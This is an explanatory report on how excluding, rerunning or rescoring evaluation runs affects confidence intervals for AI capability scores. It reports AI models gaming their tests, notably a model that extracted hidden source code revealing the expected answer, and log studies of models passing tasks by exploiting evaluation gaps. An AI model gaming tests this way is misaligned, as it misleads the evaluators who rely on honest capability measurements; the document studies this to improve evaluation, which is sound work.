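# Confidence intervals for AI capability scores after excluding evaluation runs

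## How a capability score gets its confidence interval, and why runs are left out

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. Evaluators usually publish the average score, and the more careful ones add a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score could have varied by chance. Before computing either, they often exclude some data, such as a run that crashed or a task with a faulty answer key. They then compute the interval from the remaining data, usually with the same formula they would have used for the full set. Whether a 95% interval computed this way would still contain the true score 95% of the time depends on how the evaluators decided what to exclude.

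The basic unit is a run, which is one attempt by one model at one task. Each run ends in a score, most often pass or fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a typical set-up. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, then edits the code. The grader is a set of automatic tests run on the result. Other benchmarks use different graders. According to an Epoch AI survey of benchmarking practice, SimpleQA uses a second AI model to mark the answers. Some evaluations rely on people.

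### Two sources of chance

A model rarely gets the same score twice on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a much wider spread on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. Across 23 complete passes through the same 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the grader, an AI model that wrote a new marking scheme each time.

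The other source of chance is the choice of tasks. A different but equally reasonable set of 95 tasks would have produced a different score, even if the model had behaved perfectly consistently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put the two together at a time when most question-and-answer benchmarks came with no error bars at all. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a vast imagined pool of similar ones. The score on task i is then

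s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average on that task over endlessly many runs and ε_i is the luck of this particular run. If the n tasks are independent draws, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σ²] is the average variance from luck within a task. Suppose the model's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so with one run per task, luck accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Running every task K times divides the luck term by K. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because extra runs don't reduce the variance from the choice of tasks.

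Whether the choice of tasks counts as error depends on what the score is supposed to estimate, which this report calls the target quantity and statisticians call the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. For the fixed set, only random variation between runs counts as error. For the broader universe, the choice of tasks counts too, so the interval has to be wider. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not across the broader universe.

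### Standard error, interval and coverage

The standard error is the standard deviation the average score would have if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times. For pass-or-fail scores on n independent tasks with one run each, they can estimate it as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate.

If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, its score is 60%, and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 50.4% to 69.6%. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent scores approximately follow (the central limit theorem).

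The "95%" describes the procedure that produced the interval. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times with new tasks and runs, about 95 of every 100 intervals should contain the target quantity. The proportion that actually do is the procedure's coverage. If a procedure for 95% intervals has only 80% coverage, its intervals miss the target four times as often as they should, and readers can't detect this from a single published interval.

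A simulation can test how often confidence intervals contain the true value, because the true value is known. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew true accuracies at random, generated hundreds of artificial evaluations for each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. The formula fails when a score is 0% or 100%. A model that passes all 20 tasks on a small benchmark gets a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, even though 20 passes don't prove that it can never fail.

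Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 adjustment that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. Wilson's method gives 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20. It gives about 50.2% to 69.1% for 60 out of 100, since the adjustment makes little difference in the middle of the range. An interval can therefore be somewhat too narrow even when no runs are excluded, so exclusions don't explain every shortfall in coverage.

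### Why runs on the same task belong together

Suppose the evaluators run each of the 100 tasks eight times, giving 800 results. Miller warns against using n = 800 in the formula, because eight runs on one task are not eight independent pieces of evidence about the pool of tasks. In the extreme case, where the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the last seven runs on each task add no information beyond the first.

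For the evenly spread difficulties above, where the average score is 50%, pooling all 800 results gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The correct standard error for accuracy on tasks of this kind in general is 3.2 points, so the pooled interval is little more than half as wide as it should be. (For accuracy on these 100 tasks alone, the correct standard error is 1.4 points, and the pooled interval is too wide.) The simplest fix is to average the runs within each task and treat the 100 averages as the data.

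Tasks can also resemble one another, as when several questions concern the same passage or several coding problems come from the same project. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how ignoring the grouping affects coverage, using school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the numbers and names. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed almost exactly the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

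When the data have several layers, evaluators often use the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with repeated resampling. The computer draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the evaluation, putting each back before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it resamples that task's runs in the same way, then recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores serve as the interval. Because the computer resamples whole tasks, the interval reflects the differences between them. Resampling the runs as well makes the interval slightly wider than necessary, since each task's average already includes random variation from its runs. In the example with eight runs per task, it would put the standard error at about 3.5 points instead of 3.2.

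The most important choice in bootstrapping a confidence interval is which unit to resample. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests to AI agents, has 4,806 gradings of 1,602 runs, but its bootstrap resamples the 178 tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, resamples at three levels. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, typically with eight runs per task, and its bootstrap draws families, then tasks within them, then runs. This gives an interval for the model's 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model is estimated to complete half the time. The interval often extends from about half the estimate to about double it. According to METR's analysis, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. METR (2026) made the intervals for recent models noticeably tighter by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks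 to 228.

The bootstrap cannot make up for too few groups. In Qiu's ten-template case, resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to 85%, still well short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found the plain bootstrap unreliable for small benchmarks with independent questions, too. Exclusions can add to this problem, because dropping a handful of runs or tasks can leave very few in a family.

### Why evaluators leave runs out

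The most mundane reason for leaving out runs is that the equipment failed. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, for instance when a test needs network access. It calculates that this could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller. Individual runs can fail too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark under strict memory and processor limits, and 0.5% with no limits. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway, so discarding the crashes would mostly remove failures.

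Evaluators can handle errors without excluding runs. In an experiment that compared model providers, Epoch AI counted a call that returned an error as a failure. For its public scores, it ordinarily makes sure no errors remain before it reports a number.

It is harder to decide whether to exclude runs in which the model cheated, because those runs finished and received a score. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. They searched old logs at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and found that the model had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Cheating can affect a score far more than these percentages suggest. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted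 hidden source code in one task that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs with cheating.

Sometimes runs are left out because the task itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, many of them because hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention. Removing such tasks tends to raise scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked five benchmarks and found that the average model score rose on every one.

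Evaluators may also drop a score only because it lies far from the rest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* benchmark times how long computer systems take to train a model. It repeats each measurement a set number of times, discards the lowest and highest results, and averages the rest. The benchmark measures speed rather than model capability, but the procedure would work on any set of repeated scores.

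Finally, the grader may be unreliable. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to compare the same 120 pairs of answers, to set a standard for judging AI graders. One person agreed with the other five less (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56), and the researchers left that person out.

### Three kinds of exclusion rule

All of these reasons can be good, but the confidence interval depends less on the reason for excluding runs than on the procedure used to decide which runs to exclude.

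With a per-run rule, evaluators set the criteria beforehand and judge each run only by its own record. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks asynchronously, uses such a rule. If a documented infrastructure fault makes an attempt impossible to score, the evaluators rerun it under the same configuration. A wrong answer or an exhausted budget counts as an ordinary result, and a low score never justifies an exclusion or a rerun.

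Under a comparative rule, whether a run is kept depends on how it differs from the others. For example, a training time of 40 minutes stays in the average if another run took 45, but is dropped if it is the slowest. MLPerf's trimming is a comparative rule, as is the common practice of dropping scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. Casu and colleagues applied the same sort of comparison to graders.

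An after-the-fact rule is one that evaluators choose or change after seeing the scores. Suppose a model does worse than expected, and its evaluators search the failed runs for an explanation. They find five with a slow network connection and decide that a slow connection disqualifies a run. They didn't check the connection in the runs that passed, and they wouldn't have looked for a problem if the score had been higher. The written rule still looks just like a per-run rule, because it depends only on the run's own record.

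In the earlier example of 60 passes on 100 tasks, dropping five failures leaves 60 passes out of 95, which raises the score to 63.2%. The usual formula then gives an interval from 53.5% to 72.9%. This is a naive interval, meaning a standard interval computed on the kept data as if nothing had been excluded. The calculation is the same whether the five runs were dropped because the server logged a crash, because they took far longer than the rest, or because someone looked through the failures for reasons to drop them. If the evaluators repeated the whole process many times, excluding runs in the same way each time, would 95% of those intervals contain the target quantity?

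## Rules that judge each run on its own record

With a per-run rule, the standard confidence interval is usually still valid for the average score of the runs that the rule would keep, so it rarely needs a statistical correction. However, that average may not be the one the evaluators set out to measure.

### Why the usual interval still works

Suppose the evaluators draw 100 tasks at random and run the model once on each, so that the runs are independent. Under a per-run rule, whether a run is kept depends only on that run's own record, so dropping run 17 has no bearing on run 18. The kept runs are therefore an ordinary random sample from the narrower population of runs that pass the rule, and the usual confidence interval formula works for that population's average score.

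Opinion polls work the same way. If a pollster interviews adults at random and discards everyone under 30, the remaining interviews are still a random sample of people aged 30 and over, and the confidence interval calculated from them needs no extra widening to allow for the discarded ones.

The number of kept runs varies by chance, perhaps 95 in one evaluation and 92 in the next, but this doesn't affect the interval's coverage much. Unless very few runs are kept, coverage is roughly 95% for each possible number, and so roughly 95% overall.

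The argument also holds for rules that use the score. "Drop every failed run" is a fixed rule that looks only at each run's own record, so the kept runs give a valid interval for the pass rate among passing runs. That rate is 100% by definition, so the interval is useless for measuring capability.

### How far exclusion moves the target

The average score of kept runs is E[S | K = 1] = E[SK] / P(K = 1), and the covariance of S and K is E[SK] − E[S]P(K = 1). Subtracting the average of all runs, E[S], from the average of kept runs gives

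E[S | K = 1] − E[S] = Cov(S, K) / P(K = 1)

The gap is also equal to the share of runs dropped, multiplied by the difference between the average of the kept runs and the average of the dropped ones. If a server outage wipes out 10% of runs at random, the dropped runs would have scored the same on average as the rest, so the gap is zero. (For a run that crashed, S has to mean the score it would have received on working equipment, which nobody gets to see.)

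Excluding runs that time out, by contrast, can raise the score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of short and long tasks, and a model passes 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, or 60% overall. One run in five hits the time limit, always on a long task and always without a solution. If the evaluators drop those runs, each 100 runs become 80, with the same 60 passes, and the score rises to 75%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.12, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.15, which matches the 15-point rise.

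With 80 kept runs and 60 passes, the usual 95% interval is 65.5% to 84.5%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals would contain 75%, but only about one in six would contain 60%. With more data, even fewer would contain 60%, because the intervals would shrink around 75%.

Evaluators can't observe the scores that crashed runs would have received, but they can calculate how far excluding those runs could shift the average. If the kept share is p and the kept runs average a, the average of all runs must lie between pa and pa + (1 − p). In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score, so the missing 11 could shift the overall average by about half a point at most. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's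 command line, filtered out roughly 27% of runs as infrastructure failures before breaking down how the rest ended. If a model passed 50% of its kept runs, its average over all runs could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%. The actual shift is probably much smaller, since a provider's outage has little to do with a model's ability, but the confidence interval doesn't account for it.

### Whose failure was it?

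Whether the gap is close to zero depends on what caused the failures, and failures that look identical in a log can have quite different causes. *MANGO Arena* (2026) had models run companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and 8 of the calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna failed. The simulation treated each failed call as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation, so failed calls counted as bad decisions in the results. Luna had hit an account limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures disappeared once the program stayed within the limit, so excluding them would remove noise. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round, each after spending exactly 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. Excluding DeepSeek's failed calls would hide a weakness of the model.

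Most of the evaluators who describe their rules in 2026 use roughly this rule. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes outages and environment crashes but keeps agent timeouts as failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, also scores a run as a failure if the agent's program runs out of memory. *Benchmarks as Software* grades a timed-out run on whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass. In the same analysis, the weakest agents timed out more often than they gave wrong answers, so excluding timeouts would have helped them most.

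*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer infrastructure, decides whether an attempt counts by when a failure happens rather than what caused it. If something breaks before the agent starts work, the evaluators retry without recording a score. Once the agent has started, the attempt is scored whatever happens, so an agent that disables its own network connection can't get another attempt. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt scores zero. This rule is easy to apply, but an outage that the agent didn't cause will sometimes count against the model if it happens partway through a run.

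*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) excluded no runs because of errors, even when installation failed. It estimates the performance of the model together with the equipment it ran on. Five Terminal-Bench tasks kept timing out during grading, even with a longer limit. To find out why, the evaluators ran one of them with an agent that changed nothing, and grading finished normally within the original limit. That suggested the task itself worked, so they kept all five in the results.

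Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default, but users can choose to tolerate some errors. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, runs with tolerated errors are left unscored unless the user has Inspect score the work the agent did before the error. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one wrong, one with an error, and one where the AI grader's verdict was unreadable. Inspect leaves out the last two, so the accuracy is 1/2. If the error happened while the agent was working and Inspect scores the unfinished work as incorrect, the accuracy is 1/3. The run with the unreadable verdict is still left out, although an unreadable answer from the model would count as wrong.

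Inspect scores runs that reach their limit, nearly always as "incorrect", as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. It doesn't class timeouts as errors. Users can also limit working time, which excludes the time an agent spends waiting for a busy provider. This makes a slow provider less likely to turn a pass into a failure and leaves evaluators with fewer disputable timeouts.

Preventing failures is better than excluding failed runs, if evaluators have the resources to do it. Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the least and the most computing resources. Excluding the crashed runs would not eliminate this gap, because a memory limit also affects which solutions can work. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with more resources than they needed and then choosing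 limits that didn't affect the results. The remaining errors are largely refusals by the model and answers that exceed the output limit, so a rule that excluded every run marked "error" would now exclude mostly the model's own failures.

### Several runs per task

When evaluators run each task several times, excluding runs can change how much each task counts. Suppose a model passes 50 easy tasks 90% of the time and 50 hard tasks 30% of the time, so its true average is 60%. The evaluators run each task eight times, but half the runs on the hard tasks crash, for reasons unrelated to whether those runs would have passed. If the evaluators pool the kept runs, each easy task counts twice as much as each hard one, and the score is 70%. If they average within each task first and then across tasks, the score is 60%.

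The covariance in the formula has two parts. The first arises between tasks, because tasks with low pass rates have more runs excluded. The second arises within each task, because failing runs crash more often than passing ones. Giving every task equal weight removes only the first part.

*Async-RBench* averages in this order and gives each task equal weight. *Group of Skills* instead averages over the tasks within each of three repeats, and then over the repeats, so a task that crashed in one repeat counts only about two thirds as much as the others. This makes hardly any difference when there are few crashes, but the evaluators could avoid the problem with no downside.

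Neither method helps if a task loses all its runs. If each of eight runs has an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance of losing all eight is 0.4%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 43%. The task then drops out of the average. This mostly happens to tasks that strain the equipment, so the average shifts towards measuring performance on the other tasks. The summary figures may not show how much data is missing. If a task has one correct run and one unscored run, Inspect by default averages them to 1.0 and counts one scored sample and no unscored ones, although its log keeps the individual results.

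The interval needs little adjustment, because the task averages are still independent even if some rest on fewer runs. The bootstrap also works. METR (2026) recomputes its weights for each resample. Evaluators can apply a per-run rule before or after resampling runs with the same result, since a run's record stays the same however often the computer draws it. The order would matter for a rule that compares runs with one another.

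### Reruns and spurious failures

Many evaluators replace a crashed run with a new one. If they keep trying until a run finishes, the result is a random draw from the runs that finish on that task. Reruns therefore keep every task in the average with its proper weight, but they don't correct the bias that arises when failing and passing runs on the same task crash at different rates. Suppose a model passes a task half the time, and its failing runs last so long that half of them lose their connection and crash. Two thirds of the runs that finish are passes, so rerunning until one finishes gives 67%, the same as dropping the crashed runs.

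*Accelerate Bench* sometimes resumes an interrupted run instead of restarting it. Resuming is better when possible, because a slow run that was heading for failure can still fail. The benchmark needed 768 scored runs for eight of its agents, and technical faults left another 349 unscored, so the choice between resuming and restarting could matter a good deal.

UK AISI warns about a related problem, a bug that only certain inputs trigger, because retries give those inputs extra chances of success. It advises checking whether retried runs have significantly different results from the others. This check is more informative when it compares runs of the same task. Across a whole benchmark, retried runs may do worse because crashes are more common on hard tasks, and in that case the reruns restore those tasks to their proper share of the sample.

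Evaluators need a record of the failures to check any of this. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building and testing AI applications, describes a procedure in which the software doesn't log runs with errors and then reruns only the missing examples. The final table is complete, but without a separate count, evaluators can't tell how many attempts it took.

Larger problems arise when evaluators rerun failures because they seem not to reflect the model's real ability. Suppose the true pass rate is 60%, and the evaluators rerun a quarter of the failures once. The reported rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.66. The result depends on what they do with those failures:

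| Treatment of a quarter of the failures | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 60% |
| Rerun them once | 66% |
| Drop them | 66.7% |
| Count them as passes | 70% |
| Rerun them once, along with a quarter of the passes | 60% |

The naive interval around the score after reruns would contain 60% about 77% of the time with 100 tasks and about 2% of the time with 1,000 tasks.

Whether 66% is wrong depends on what happened in those runs. If a bug makes a pass impossible in a random 10% of runs, a model that would otherwise pass 66.7% of the time passes 60%, and a quarter of its failures come from the affected runs. Rerunning those failures brings the score close to the right answer. But if there is no bug, and the reviewers have found a plausible excuse for a quarter of the ordinary failures, the same procedure produces the same published numbers and overstates the score by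 six points.

Guidelines published by METR (2024) defined spurious failures as ones that are unrelated to underlying capability and easy to fix in a way that works across nearly all tasks. These included refusals and giving up early as well as infrastructure bugs. Evaluators could fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success. They were not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and the guidelines treated a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming the evaluation.

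The guidelines were deliberately lopsided because METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work by its developers, and because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. An interval computed from the adjusted score is therefore an interval for the model's performance after that work, not its performance as tested, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that the fixes would have worked.

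METR tested that assumption on a small scale in 2024. In its evaluation of GPT-4o, METR judged 78 of 152 failed runs (51%) to be spurious. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point, and sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. If that rate held for all spurious failures, a model with a 60% pass rate would rise to about 68%, whereas counting them all as passes would give about 80%. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate (the Wilson interval for four out of ten is 17% to 69%), and METR had chosen a kind of mistake it expected to be easy to fix. Even so, counting spurious failures as passes looks too generous.

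The problem was bigger when METR tested OpenAI's o1 models later that year. It judged around 70% of the failures it saw to be spurious, though experience with earlier models suggested that a little effort would fix only about half of these. METR tried to fix them by changing the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Performance rose substantially after a small amount of work, but many fixable failures remained when METR's access to the models ended, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. A confidence interval for the measured score could not have provided that limit, since most of the uncertainty was about how the same models would do with a better scaffold.

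METR now does most of this work before the scored runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and deal with spurious failures on a small development set, then move to a separate test set for about 1,000 runs. A fix chosen on the development set can't favour particular runs in the test set, because those runs haven't happened yet. Some judgement remains, because METR often has to restart runs when infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and human reviewers decide the scores of runs that look like cheating.

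### Where the argument can fail

Exclusions often come in clumps. If a server fails for an hour and ruins 40 runs, the remaining scores are still as independent as they were before. The same is true of decisions that depend only on which runs finished. *Accelerate Bench* had 65 more usable runs than it needed and kept the three most recent for each agent and task. The choice depended on completion time and run status, never on scores, so the surplus does no harm. If the staff had launched an extra run whenever a score disappointed them, keeping the latest runs would have raised the average. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) explicitly rules out selecting a higher-scoring rerun because a task failed.

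Scores are not independent when one run's behaviour affects whether another is kept, even if the rule looks at one record at a time. For example, if many runs share one account's request limit, a few that make many calls can cause the rest to fail. Evaluators can avoid this by running fewer tasks in parallel or giving each run its own request limit.

A rule also has to settle in advance how to treat unfamiliar errors. Under "exclude infrastructure failures", someone must decide whether each new error message qualifies, possibly after seeing which models it affects. *Benchmarks as Software* avoids this by listing the outcomes to keep (a pass, a completed wrong answer or an agent timeout) and filtering out everything else. *Async-RBench* avoids it with the opposite default, and reruns a task only after a documented fault. The *Async-RBench* default seems safer for a capability score, because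 an unfamiliar error that the model caused will usually count against the model instead of being excluded.

Reviewers need to look for faults in both passing and failing runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs passed, and a network fault affected 10 of the 100 without changing any result. If 6 of those 10 passed, dropping all 10 leaves 54 passes out of 90, still 60%. Reviewers who check only the failures would drop 4 runs and report 60 out of 96, or 62.5%, while those who check only the passes would drop 6 and report 54 out of 94, or 57.4%.

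One-sided review is common, often for good reasons. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asked evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. CAISI uses AI models to review transcripts for cheating and for faults in tools and tasks, and one of its early methods flagged successful solutions that differed from the intended one. It also told the reviewing models whether each run had succeeded, because they struggled to tell from the transcript. Reviewers may need that information to find cheating, but not to find network faults. For equipment faults, evaluators can hide the scores and apply the same check to every run, or to a random sample of passes and failures if there are too many to read.

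## Three ways to score a run in which the model cheated

A run in which the model cheated usually has a score, unlike most runs that crash, and evaluators have to decide whether to count the run as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success. METR tried all three when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. With cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard method, the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Without the cheating runs, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

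METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that with a score of 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. With a score of 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

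The confidence intervals account for chance differences between tasks and between runs, but not for the choice of how to score runs in which the model cheated, so they don't help to choose between these figures. The interval from 5 to 40 hours excludes 71 hours, and the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours excludes 11.3 hours.

### From passes to a time horizon

To get a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of passing a task to the time t that a skilled person would need for it:

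P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine tasks from one family together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

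The suite used for Sol has few long tasks with which to estimate the far end of this curve. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The figures of 71 and 270 hours therefore come from extending the curve well past the longest task.

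Small changes in the data greatly change an extended curve. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks. If it also passes 50% of 16-hour tasks, the curve through those two points gives a time horizon of 16 hours. If it passes 70% of the 16-hour tasks, the time horizon is 91 hours, and if it passes 80%, about 1,830 hours.

METR's three-level bootstrap refits the curve to every resample. Discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data. With so few long tasks left, most of those in some resamples will by chance be ones that Sol passed. The curve then hardly falls over the suite's range of task lengths, and it crosses 50% only at thousands of hours. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is 160 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite.

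A task loses all its data only if the model cheated in every run. METR usually launches six runs per task. If Sol had cheated in half its runs at random, each task would have had a 1 in 64 chance of losing all six, for an expected loss of about 0.5 of the 31 long tasks. METR lost several, so the cheating was probably concentrated in particular tasks, either because they had a loophole or because Sol couldn't solve them.

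Counting cheating as failure gives a much narrower interval because METR keeps every task in the fit by scoring the cheating runs as zero. The interval doesn't reflect any doubt about whether zero is the right score. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. By November it was using harder tasks, on which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

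### What each treatment measures

Clinical trials have long had a similar problem. In a trial of a painkiller, some patients will take a second drug because the first isn't working well enough. Their final pain scores are real, but reflect both drugs. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, calls taking the second drug an intercurrent event, which is an event that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists.

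ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. If a patient switches drugs, that is an intercurrent event, and the researchers have to decide which question they are asking. If the trial ends before they can measure a patient's outcome, the data are missing, and they have to handle the gap, but the question stays the same. A run with cheating is an intercurrent event, whereas a run cut short by an outage is missing data. The evaluators therefore have to decide what they want to know before they can choose a statistical treatment for a run with cheating.

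Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 60, ten of them by cheating. It didn't cheat in any of the 40 runs that failed. The names in the second column of this table come from clinical trials, except for "conditional on a valid run", which describes what discarding does:

| Treatment of the ten runs | Type of target quantity | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | Treatment policy | How often does the model pass, by whatever means? | 60% |
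| Count as failures | Composite | How often does it pass without cheating? | 50% |
| Discard | Conditional on a valid run | When it doesn't cheat, how often does it pass? | 55.6% |
| Estimate what would have happened | Hypothetical | How often would it pass if it never cheated? | 50% to 60% |

In the painkiller trial, a treatment-policy analysis uses the final pain scores whether or not patients took the second drug. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a composite analysis as one that changes the definition of the outcome to include the event. For example, it could count anyone who needed the second drug as a treatment failure. A hypothetical analysis estimates how much pain those patients would have had if the second drug had not been available.

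The usual 95% intervals are 50.4% to 69.6% when cheating runs count as passes, 40.2% to 59.8% when they count as failures, and 45.3% to 65.8% when they are discarded. Each interval is sound for the question in its own row, because each treatment scores a run using only that run's record. The intervals overlap a good deal, but this doesn't mean that the treatments agree, because they use almost the same data and the gaps between the three scores come entirely from the ten cheating runs.

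Discarding the run is the hardest of the three to interpret when evaluators compare models. ICH warns that removing some patients' measurements can undo the balance that randomisation created between the groups. Benchmarks create balance by giving every model the same tasks, and discarding runs can undo that too. Suppose two models solve the same 50 tasks out of 100. On the other 50, one model tries honestly and fails, while the other cheats every time. If the evaluators discard the cheating runs, the honest model scores 50% and the cheating model scores 100%, although both solved the same tasks.

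A fairer comparison would use only the tasks on which neither model would cheat. These tasks resemble a principal stratum in a clinical trial, the group of patients who would not have had the intercurrent event. In the example, both models would score 100%, but the comparison would not measure their performance on the harder half of the benchmark. With real models, it is also hard to know which tasks qualify, because a model that didn't cheat in six runs might cheat in the seventh.

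Fleming (2025) regrets that many trials, influenced by the ICH guideline, have proposed hypothetical or principal-stratum strategies for their main results, since these strategies depend on what happens to patients after randomisation. The same objection applies to evaluations, where the strategies depend on how the model behaves during the run. The composite score avoids this problem because it uses every run on every task and doesn't require guessing what else might have happened.

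### What the score would have been without cheating

Many readers of a capability score will still want the hypothetical figure, because they want to know what the model can do. A pass by cheating is weak evidence of whether the model could have passed without cheating.

The worst-case bounds work as they do for crashed runs. In the example, the score would be 50% if none of the ten cheating runs would have passed honestly, and 60% if all of them would have. To allow for sampling error, the evaluators can take the lower end of the interval around 50% and the upper end of the interval around 60%. The resulting interval, 40.2% to 69.6%, contains the hypothetical rate at least about 95% of the time. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, it would shrink to between 49% and 61%, but more data of this kind would never make it narrower than ten points.

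The bounds get wider if the model also cheated in some of the runs it failed. Suppose it tried to cheat in five of the 40 failed runs. Counting cheating as failure still gives 50%, and discarding all 15 runs with cheating gives 50 out of 85, or 58.8%. The upper bound rises to 65%, because the model might have passed those five tasks if it had spent its time solving them.

The correct score within the bounds depends mostly on why the model cheats. If it cheats only when it is stuck, its honest attempts would have failed, and the correct score is 50%. If it cheats out of habit, whether or not it could have solved the task, the cheating runs would have passed about as often as the others without cheating, so discarding them gives the correct score, 55.6%. If it cheats mainly on tasks it would have found easy, the correct score is closer to 60%.

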